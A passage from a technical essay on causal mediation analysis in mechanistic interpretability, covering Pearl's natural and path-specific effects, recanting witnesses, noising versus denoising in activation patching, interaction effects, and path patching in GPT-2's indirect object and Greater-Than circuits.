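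Natural effects are hard to measure in people. According to Pearl, Robins and Greenland pointed out in 1992 that an experimenter would have to test the same group with and without treatment to learn what each person's M would have been. Statisticians therefore rely on assumptions, and *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four that Pearl's approach requires. The first three are that the measured background variables account for all confounding between A and B, between M and B, and between A and M. The fourth, cross-world independence, is that $B(a,m)$ is independent of $M(a')$ given those variables. No trial can check the fourth directly, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

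In the simplest case, with no confounding at all, the natural direct effect becomes a weighted average of controlled direct effects:

$$\sum_m \left(\mathbb{E}[B \mid a,m] - \mathbb{E}[B \mid a',m]\right) P(m \mid a')$$

### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

An edge in a circuit is often one step on a longer route, so researchers may want the effect along a particular path. Pearl defines this effect for a chosen set of edges, $g$. When A changes, every edge in $g$ passes the change on, while every edge outside $g$ still carries the value its source had under $a'$. The resulting change in B is the $g$-specific effect. If $g$ contains only the edge from A to B, this is the natural direct effect, and if $g$ contains every other edge, it is the natural indirect effect. Path patching applies the same idea to a neural network.

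Experiments cannot always determine a path-specific effect. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so we would have to treat pneumonia as if the patient took AZT on the direct path and as if the patient did not on the path through antibiotics.

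Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it must take one value along one path and a different value along another. R is a recanting witness if $g$ contains a path from A to R and a path from R to B, while another path from R to B lies at least partly outside $g$. The version with painkillers has no recanting witness. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so blocking the edge from painkillers to survival is equivalent to blocking the edge from AZT to headaches, and the effect can be computed from experiments.

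The proof uses two small systems that no experiment can tell apart. A and R are binary, and R also depends on a hidden state with three equally likely values.

| Hidden state | System 1: R if A = 0 | System 1: R if A = 1 | System 2: R if A = 0 | System 2: R if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both systems, R equals 1 in two thirds of cases when A = 0 and in one third when A = 1. But changing A flips R in every case in System 1 and in only a third of cases in System 2. Now let V copy R, and let B be 1 if R, V or a fair coin is 1. With A = 0, B is 1 with probability 5/6 in both systems. To find the effect along A → R → V → B, set V to the value R takes when A = 1, and compute B from that V and the value R takes when A = 0. In System 1, one of those two values is always 1, so B is always 1 and the effect is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. In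 System 2, both values are 0 in hidden state 3, so B is 1 with probability 5/6 and the effect is 5/6 − 5/6 = 0.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the theorem that, under Pearl's structural model and without hidden common causes, a path-specific effect can be computed from the data if and only if there is no recanting witness. With hidden common causes, a wider condition applies, the recanting district, which *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) attributes to Shpitser (2013). Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, since the effect along one path doesn't depend on the values passed along other paths.

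*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines a common case in which A affects Z, M and the outcome, Z affects M and the outcome, and M affects the outcome. One can switch the four paths from A to the outcome from $a$ to $a'$ one at a time and record the change in the outcome as each path's effect. The standard assumptions determine the effects of the direct path and the path through M alone. For the two paths through Z, the recanting witness, they determine only the sum of the effects, because switching one path without the other would require Z to have its values under $a$ and $a'$ at once.

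Another option is to study a path that avoids the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) considers the effect of A on the outcome through a second mediator, with the first mediator held at its untreated value wherever it appears. If the first mediator is measured, this effect can be computed under three assumptions, one of which again concerns different counterfactual worlds. The paper mainly addresses the harder case in which the witness is hidden. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested counterfactuals so that future randomised trials can test claims about mediation. Its results remain closely linked to the nested definitions except when there is a recanting witness.

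### What changes when every activation can be set

Most of these difficulties arise because researchers can't observe the same patient under two treatments at once, but they can run a network twice on the same prompt, for as many prompts as they need. To compute $B(a', M(a))$, a researcher runs the network with A at $a$, saves M, then runs it again with A at $a'$ and overwrites M with the saved value. This requires no assumption about cross-world independence, because both values of M are recorded for every prompt. In a network, a researcher could easily distinguish Systems 1 and 2 by counting how often R flips.

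*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* counts a natural direct effect as empirically meaningful only if there is an account of how the intervention could be carried out. In a neural network, the code that performs the intervention provides this account. A recanting witness, meaning a component R that lies on both a path of interest and a path to be excluded, is not an obstacle either, because the researcher can send one stored value of R to V and another to B.

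With full access to activations, a researcher can compute every nested counterfactual, but only for mediators they have identified. If V is not on the list of nodes, patching R combines the effect of the direct route to B with the effect of the route through V, just as hiding M did in the linear example.

The recanting witness is also unavoidable in transformers. The residual stream bypasses every component, so anything upstream of a mediator M reaches the output both through M and around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that activation patching does not measure what researchers have usually assumed it measures.

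### Noising and denoising

In activation patching, the cause is the prompt, the mediator M is the patched component and the outcome Y is usually a logit difference. Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one. Four runs are possible, with M and everything that bypasses it each in its clean or its corrupted state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PIE} &= Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') \\
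\text{NIE} &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) \\
\text{INT} &= Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')
\end{aligned}
$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is how much a clean M adds to a corrupted run. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is how much a clean run loses when M is corrupted. The interaction effect (INT) is the part of M's contribution that depends on what the rest of the network is doing. NIE is exactly the sum of PIE and INT, since two of the terms cancel when they are added.

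The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl's version keeps the cause, here the prompt, at its reference value, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this quantity PIE. They take their terms from VanderWeele, who followed Robins and Greenland and reserved "natural indirect effect" for the version that keeps the cause at its changed value.

Two artificial cases show how much noising and denoising results can differ. M and its bypass are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run. The table also includes a case in which the output is the sum of M and its bypass.

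| Output | Both on | Only M on | Only bypass on | Both off | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M OR bypass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| M AND bypass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M + bypass | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When either M or the bypass is enough to produce the output (OR), noising M has no effect because the bypass still produces it. When both are needed (AND), denoising M alone has no effect because M can't produce the output by itself. M is one of two causes in both cases, but a researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss it in one case.

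The total effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect (PIE), the interaction (INT) and the pure direct effect (PDE). The pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, is the contribution of the bypass when M is corrupted. Pearl's patient is an example of the AND case, where the effect requires both aspirin (M) and the drug's own action (the bypass), so PIE and PDE are both 0 and the whole effect is interaction.

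"Pure" refers to the routes that go around M and does not mean that M affects the output directly. PIE includes every path from M to the output, through any number of later components, so it describes a component and cannot by itself establish an edge.

### How large the interaction can be

Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where M writes to it, into the final metric. Write $\delta_M$ for the change in M's output between the two prompts and $\delta_R$ for the change in everything that bypasses M. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

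$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_R, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_R\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average of Ψ's matrix of second derivatives over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs, and the maximum is taken over the same region. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how much the slope in one direction changes as we move in another. INT is M's effect with the bypass clean minus M's effect with the bypass corrupted, which equals the integral of the second derivative along both directions. For example, if Ψ is the product of M and the bypass, the relevant second derivative is 1, so changing both M and the bypass from 0 to 1 gives INT = 1, as in the AND case.

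INT is zero if M or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts, or if Ψ simply adds their contributions. If both changes halve, the product of their sizes falls to a quarter while M's own effect falls only by about half, so interactions should matter less when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads of the indirect object circuit from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and INT was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

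They also ranked all the attention heads by NIE and by PIE on several tasks and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural, and 0.603 for a gender-bias task. For the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when the corruption only swapped the two names and 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. It was 0.513 for the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and the corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01.

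On the last two tasks, agreement was even weaker in larger models. The rank correlation fell to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. Some of this disagreement may come from heads that hardly matter, because the correlation also includes heads with effects near zero. But the results for individual heads show that important heads change rank too.

Test models with known wiring rarely have interactions. Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights, stores each variable in its own subspace, so contributions usually add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs and found that in 99 of them the interaction effect (INT) was below 0.00001 for every mediator and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. A method that finds the right edges in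 such models has therefore hardly been tested on interactions.

### Interactions in the indirect object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt used the same template as the clean one but three new, unrelated names. The table shows some of the results in units of logit difference, with each head's rank from most helpful to most harmful.

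| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
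| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising makes name mover head 9.6 look like one of the three most harmful heads in the network, but patching its clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) adds more than one logit to the right answer. Denoising makes S-inhibition head 8.6 look useless, although it is the most important head by noising.

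The earlier heads (duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads) detect a repeated name and pass that information on. Their PIE is low because the corrupted prompt has no repetition for the rest of the network to process, and it contains neither Mary nor John, except by chance. Even if a name mover received the correct signal from head 8.6, it would have to copy some other name, so the logit difference between Mary and John would barely change. Head 9.9 can still have a high PIE because its patched output already contains "Mary".

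The result depends on the corrupted prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the prompt only by swapping the two names, the interactions nearly vanished and the two rankings almost agreed. But none of the four induction heads then ranked in the top 26 by NIE, not even head 5.5, which had ranked second. A name still repeats after the swap, so the induction heads, which detect repetition, behave much as before. The corrupted prompt that makes the measurement most consistent can therefore hide part of the mechanism.

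PIE also varied a lot across prompts. Its standard deviation was larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

### Components patched together

Circuit studies usually patch whole groups of components. Let $Y(C)$ be the output of a clean run in which every component in the set C has its corrupted value. For two components,

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{A,B\}) = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A,B)$$

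where xINT, the cross-interaction, is the change in either component's NIE once the other is ablated. Larger groups add a term for every subset of two or more components. For a circuit of 26 heads this makes about 67 million terms, which single-head scores do not reveal.

The same dependence can have either sign, depending on how the interaction is defined. In the AND case, INT is +1 because M matters more when the bypass is clean. If we treat the bypass as a second component, the cross-interaction is −1 because M matters less once the bypass is ablated. With OR, both signs are reversed.

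Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is running, since ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this circuit's edges also hurt more than removing the whole model.

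Cross-interactions between pairs of heads may be evidence for edges. If A acts only through B, ablating both does no more damage than ablating one, so the cross-interaction is negative. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had a negative value, the largest in magnitude being −0.503 for heads 8.6 and 5.5. This fits the circuit diagram, where the S-inhibition heads depend on information from those earlier heads.

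However, two heads can produce the same result even if neither passes information to the other. If a third component needs input from both, as in the AND case, ablating either one removes the whole effect. A negative cross-interaction is therefore evidence that two components contribute to the same process, but showing an edge between them requires intervening on what one sends to the other.

A positive cross-interaction suggests that two groups of heads have overlapping functions. Several backup heads matter more after the name movers are ablated, as in the original knockout experiments. For example, head 10.2's NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switches from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers hardly respond to this ablation, even though their own INT is negative. So a head's INT with the whole network does not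 show which other heads it interacts with. A positive cross-interaction also does not always mean overlap. S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers, and ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harmful effect of negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62.

In the Greater-Than task, cross-interactions raise doubts about a published wiring. Hanna and colleagues (2023) had described the early MLPs of GPT-2 small as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating MLP 1 alone reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. MLPs 2 and 3 also had a positive cross-interaction, of 0.134, where a pure chain would give a negative one. The chain is therefore an incomplete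 description, although there may still be an edge from MLP 2 to MLP 3, since a chain and an overlap can coexist and the overlap may be stronger.

### The weight of an edge depends on everything else

The same reasoning applies when B is a component inside the network instead of the final output. Let $s$ be the state in which the experimenter holds all other nodes. The direct effect of A on B is then

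$$w(s) = B(a,s) - B(a',s)$$

which is a controlled direct effect with a different value for each choice of $s$. If B is on only when A and M are both on, the edge from A to B has weight 1 with M on and weight 0 with M off. One experimenter who freezes M at its clean value finds an edge, another who freezes it at its corrupted value finds none, and both have measured correctly.

When B reads A's output directly, a given change in that output adds the same vector to B's input whatever the other components write, apart from the effect of normalisation. The interaction arises when B processes that input. A researcher can therefore work out what A contributes to B's input almost without considering the rest of the network, but to work out A's effect on B's output, they must choose values for the other components.

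A published edge weight is hard to interpret unless the paper states the values at which the other components were held. The most informative report gives the weight against both a clean and a corrupted background. If the two agree, the average weight depends little on which background is used, but the weights may still differ on individual prompts in opposite directions that cancel. Holding a component at its average over many prompts is less useful here because no single input produces that state, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that such an ablation defines neither PIE nor INT.

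### Assumptions behind the claim

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state the assumptions under which their experiments support a causal claim, and they list three such assumptions for activation patching.

1. *Completeness*: the chosen components account for all the causal routes.
2. *No dormant parallel routes*: patching does not switch on a circuit that is inactive in the normal run.
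3. *An adequate metric*: the measured behaviour reflects the causal property of interest.

Each of these assumptions can fail for a single edge. An omitted MLP may carry the effect, a backup head may start contributing after an ablation, or the logit difference may not reflect what B received. Head 11.2 shows that the assumption about dormant routes is false for some ablations in the indirect object circuit. Measuring a change in the output does not test any of the three assumptions, so Lin and Liu distinguish validation (what changed after the intervention) from identification (why that change supports this mechanism and no other).

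An audit of 30 interpretability papers found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would seldom reveal such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A later re-coding reached only 0.08 against the earlier labels. A separate audit covered the main texts of ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and only one person coded. It also found no dedicated section, though six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. Explicit sections are therefore missing from some prominent papers, but the audits do not establish how common the omission is.

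*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case using Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs: whether A and B correlate, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have been different on this particular input if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. If patching a group of components changes the output on average, that group is sufficient to shift the behaviour. The experiment does not show that the group is necessary, or that no other group could do the same, although papers often call it "the" circuit.

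In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They placed many claims on a rung of the causal ladder according to the verb used, treating words such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, and they acknowledge that some of these words may be used only by convention. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the papers' language is ambiguous than that their results are wrong.

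Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is mostly compatible with the ease of computing nested counterfactuals in a network, because computing activations doesn't establish what they mean. A researcher can compute how head 9.9 would have responded on a given prompt if head 8.6 had sent it a different vector, provided they specify which other components stay fixed. Whether that vector means "do not copy John" is a claim about a concept, and many different interpretations could fit the same runs.

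## Path patching as a test of a direct connection

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for their study of the indirect object circuit. The weight it gives an edge depends on which other components the experimenter holds fixed and which they recompute.

### The four runs

Path patching needs a sender head, one or more receivers and two prompts. In the indirect object experiments, the original prompt repeats a name and the new prompt contains three unrelated names. A receiver can be a head's query (which sets what the head looks for), its key or its value. It can also be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

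1. Run the model on the new prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save all activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give the sender its value from run 1 and hold every other head at its value from run 2. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation layers. Record what each receiver would get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receivers with the recorded values, and let everything after them respond. Compare the logit difference with that of run 2.

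The result is averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. In run 4, the sender has its original value again, so the change enters the network only at the receivers. Later heads can then respond freely, so self-repair may shrink the score of a real edge.

Path patching gives one score for the whole set of receivers. When Wang and colleagues looked for heads that feed the name movers, they patched the queries of all three name movers together, so the result doesn't show which one depends on the sender. Run 4 also fixes each of those queries at its recorded value, so a change in name mover 9.9 can't alter the query of name mover 10.0. When such interactions within a group mattered to an experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' whole outputs and recomputed everything downstream.

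### What the MLPs can carry

Run 3 freezes the other heads but not the MLPs, so the MLPs can still carry the change. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP comes after its heads, so there are $b-a$ MLPs between a head in layer $a$ and a head in a later layer $b$. The change can go through or around each one, which makes $2^{b-a}$ routes at a single token position. There are two routes from S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, and 128 from duplicate-token head 0.1 to S-inhibition head 7.9. Half of those 128 pass through the first MLP, the only MLP whose removal on its own badly hurts the task.

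When path patching recomputes MLPs, it can count an effect that passes through an MLP as part of a direct edge. Let the sender's output be $h$, let an unmeasured MLP compute $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$, and let the receiver's input be $r = h + 2m$. On the original prompt $h$ is 3, so $m$ is 2 and $r$ is 7. The new prompt sets $h$ to 0. If we recompute $m$, it drops to 0 and $r$ falls by 7. If we freeze $m$ at 2, $r$ falls by only 3, to 4. The MLP therefore mediates 4 of the 7 units that path patching with recomputed MLPs assigns to the edge from $h$ to $r$.

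Two other wirings lead to worse errors:

| Receiver's input | Fall in $r$ with $m$ recomputed | Fall in $r$ with $m$ frozen |
|---|---|---|
| $h + 2m$ | 7 | 3 |
| $2m$ | 4 | 0 |
| $h - 1.5m$ | 0 | 3 |

Path patching finds an edge when $r = 2m$, even though the receiver reads nothing from the sender. When $r = h - 1.5m$, the receiver does read the sender, but path patching finds no edge because the MLP cancels the signal on this pair of prompts.

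A transformer offers a cheap way to freeze everything in between. Since the input of B is a sum of earlier outputs, an experimenter can replace A's term in that sum and leave the other terms alone:

$$x_B \;\to\; x_B - o_A(\text{original}) + o_A(\text{new})$$

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines an intervention on an edge this way. In the example, this intervention gives a fall of 3, while the procedure of Wang and colleagues gives a fall of 7. Both papers call the result a direct effect.

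### Hypotheses about many paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. It also reversed the test. The researcher names the paths that supposedly account for a behaviour and patches all the others, rather than patching one path and looking for a change. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

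This requires sending different inputs along different paths through the same component. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and connections that skip each of them:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input occurs four times, once for each path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy the shared parts of the network so that each occurrence can take its own value:

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

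To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use the output of $f_0$, the researcher sets $x_3$ to a counterfactual input and leaves the other three at the reference input.

A complete hypothesis specifies the computational graph, the important paths, the distribution of input pairs and a measure $\delta$ of how far two outputs differ. Write $G_H(x_r,x_c)$ for the output when the important paths get the reference input $x_r$ and all others get the counterfactual $x_c$. The average unexplained effect and the proportion explained are

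$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\,G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)\right], \qquad \text{explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\,G(x_c)\big)\right]}$$

The denominator is the effect of patching every path, which is 7 in the example with $r = h + 2m$. Suppose a researcher claims that only the direct path from $h$ to $r$ matters. Patching the path through the MLP gives $r = 3 + 0 = 3$ instead of 7, which leaves 4 of the 7 units unexplained, so the claim explains 43% of the effect. The claim that only the path through the MLP matters gives $r = 0 + 4 = 4$ and explains 57%. Treating the MLP as a step on a path lets the researcher state and test the difference between these two claims.

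Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text completes a later "N" with "athan". In the textbook mechanism, a previous-token head records at each token which token came before it, and an induction head attends to tokens whose recorded predecessor matches the current token. Their transformer had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They identified one previous-token head and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, and measured changes in the model's loss on 100,000 passages of web text.

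| Routes counted as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The textbook mechanism | 28.2% |
| Plus routes through first-layer heads that read the same token | 48.6% |
| Plus a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Plus routes by which head 1.5 favours tokens that often repeat | 73.5% |

In the textbook account, the induction heads take their query directly from the current token. Patching every other route to the query left 48.7% of the effect explained. Allowing that token to reach the query through first-layer heads as well raised the figure to 72.6%. Part of the apparent direct edge therefore ran through other heads, and the final hypothesis still left over a quarter of the effect unexplained, even though the model was very small.

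A hypothesis can score highly even if it omits paths that affect the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical voters who decide by majority. With five voters, a hypothesis that includes any three fully explains the result, although the other two vote as well. Paths can also cancel each other out. If $f_0(x) \approx -x$ on the chosen data, the path through $f_0$ and the path around it each affect the output, but patching both with the same counterfactual changes almost nothing. The hypothesis that neither path matters then passes the test because it predicts the output on those data, even though it describes the network's connections incorrectly.

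The direction of patching also matters, because denoising can miss a direct connection that noising reveals. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, restores the answer, because the head then passes its signal to the neuron anyway. Noising everything outside the circuit preserves the answer only if a third connection, from the head to the neuron, stays clean. A researcher who reported the smallest set of connections that restores the answer under denoising would therefore omit the edge from the head to the neuron.

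### Comparing tests of directness

Researchers have several ways to check whether an influence of A on B is direct. Here M is a suspected mediator.

| Test | Positive result | Negative result | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A everywhere, then patch only A's term in B's input | B changes both times, so B reads A | B changes only the first time, so other components mediate the influence | Normalisation can change B's input without a real reading; B may be unresponsive in this particular run |
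| Patch A with M free, then with M frozen | Freezing M alters the change in B, so M carries part of the influence | Freezing M makes no difference, so M carries no net influence | Unmeasured components beside M still carry the change; two routes through M may cancel |
| Patch A and M separately, then together | The joint effect on the output differs from the sum, so the effects of A and M depend on each other | The joint effect equals the sum, which gives no sign of dependence on these prompts | Two redundant components look like a chain; overlap and cooperation may cancel |
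| Add omitted components to the nodes, freeze them and repeat | The edge survives, so it is direct relative to the longer list | The edge disappears, so the new nodes carried it | Some components may still be missing; a threshold may remove an edge once its effect is split |

Lieberum and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on the logit of the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect, then measured the total effect of each by patching it. The two measures agreed only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly through the later heads that copy the correct letter. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues suggest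 that later parts of the model may reduce overconfident logits, but they did not test this and also list possible artefacts of the method.

Freezing a suspected mediator tests only whether the influence depends on that mediator. If head 7.9 still influences head 9.9 when MLP 7 is frozen, the influence could pass through MLP 8. If the influence disappears, MLP 7 was necessary for it under those conditions.

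Refining the node set can also make a real influence seem to vanish. In the example, the original edge had a strength of 7. Once the MLP is a node, 3 of those units go directly to the receiver and 4 go through the MLP. A researcher who keeps only edges with a strength of at least 5 would report a connection before the refinement and none after it. Comparing the total strength of the new routes with the strength of the old edge would show that the influence is still there.

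Normalisation is a problem even when every head and MLP is frozen. Before a component reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales it according to its overall size. Suppose this layer divides a vector by its length, the stream is (3, 4), the sender writes only the first coordinate, and the receiver reads only the second. The receiver gets 4/5, or 0.8. If the experimenter sets the first coordinate to 0, the receiver gets 1, even though its weights ignore that coordinate. An arrow in a circuit diagram usually isn't meant to describe this kind of influence. Repeating the test with the scale held fixed removes it and leaves the effect of what the receiver reads from the sender. Lieberum and colleagues hold the scale fixed when they calculate direct effects on the logits. They note that a single component usually changes the final scale little, although ablating large contributors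 in the last layers may change it a lot.

Attention creates another ambiguity, because a sender can affect a head through its query, key or value. Wang and colleagues found that duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the S-inhibition heads through both their keys and their values, but with opposite signs. Patching the whole input at once would add the two effects together, so the measured effect might be small. An arrow may also be missing because nobody tested for the connection. Wang and colleagues searched for influences on the name movers' queries but not on their keys or values, because they expected the keys to carry little relevant information and the values to copy the name.

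Most of these tests also put the network in a state that no prompt produces. In the example, freezing $m$ keeps it at 2 while $h$ is 0, although on real inputs $m$ is always 0 when $h$ is 0. If $h$ is never negative, $m$ never exceeds $h$, so a receiver that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m-h)$ outputs 0 on every real input. In the frozen run it outputs 2, so the test would find an edge that the model never uses.

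Choosing replacement values from similar prompts reduces this risk. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" and replaced the outputs of single heads with values from either a prompt containing another number or a prompt corrupted with random noise. The model normally completed the range with a number 88.1% of the time. Replacing the output of head 5.6 with values from the noisy prompt reduced this to 82.5%, while values from the prompt with another number left it at 88.0%. They suspect that this head helps the model recognise that a number came before the hyphen. If so, the noise removed a different piece of information from the one under study. But they had no known mechanism to compare against, so they could not say which version was more accurate.

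### Edges in the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues plotted the effects of single edges but reported few of them as numbers. The table lists the main connections they found by path patching, along with the number of MLPs that could carry each one.

| Edge | Result | MLPs in between |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers → logits | Large drop in the logit difference | 2–3 |
| Negative name movers → logits | Large rise in the logit difference | 1–2 |
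| S-inhibition heads → name movers' queries | Significant drop; attention moves from "Mary" towards the first "John" | 1–3 |
| Heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 → S-inhibition heads' values | Significant drop | 1–8 |
| Previous-token heads → induction heads' keys | Significant drop | 1–4 |

The edge from the name movers to the logits has the strongest evidence of being direct, because two further checks bypass the MLPs. Wang and colleagues multiplied the name movers' outputs by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Over 500 examples, a name mover's attention to a name correlated with how much its output favoured that name, at above 0.81. They also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers therefore write the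 signal in a form that the output can use, although the later MLPs may still modify it.

The edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers has a different kind of support. Wang and colleagues measured the receivers themselves and saw their attention shift in the expected direction, so the result doesn't rest on the final logits alone. To learn what the S-inhibition heads send, they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing only the information about which position held the repeated name took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the identity of the name took it to 1.77, and reversing both took it to −3.16. A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

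$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. These numbers describe the total effect of the S-inhibition heads on the output through all paths, so they are not weights for the edge to the name movers.

The same approach links the earlier heads to the S-inhibition heads. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads caused a drop at least 88% as large as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. This is consistent with the earlier heads supplying the position to the S-inhibition heads. The identity of the name must reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, perhaps from the second "John", which they attend to.

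Together these results are good evidence for the order in which the groups act and what they pass on, but weaker evidence for individual edges, because Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLPs to future work.

### Later uses and a faster search

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis in GPT-2 medium, again patching paths between heads and recomputing the MLPs. They found the same groups of heads, but the one active negative name mover worked differently. It attended only to the repeated name and lowered that name's logit, making it the most important head for the logit difference.

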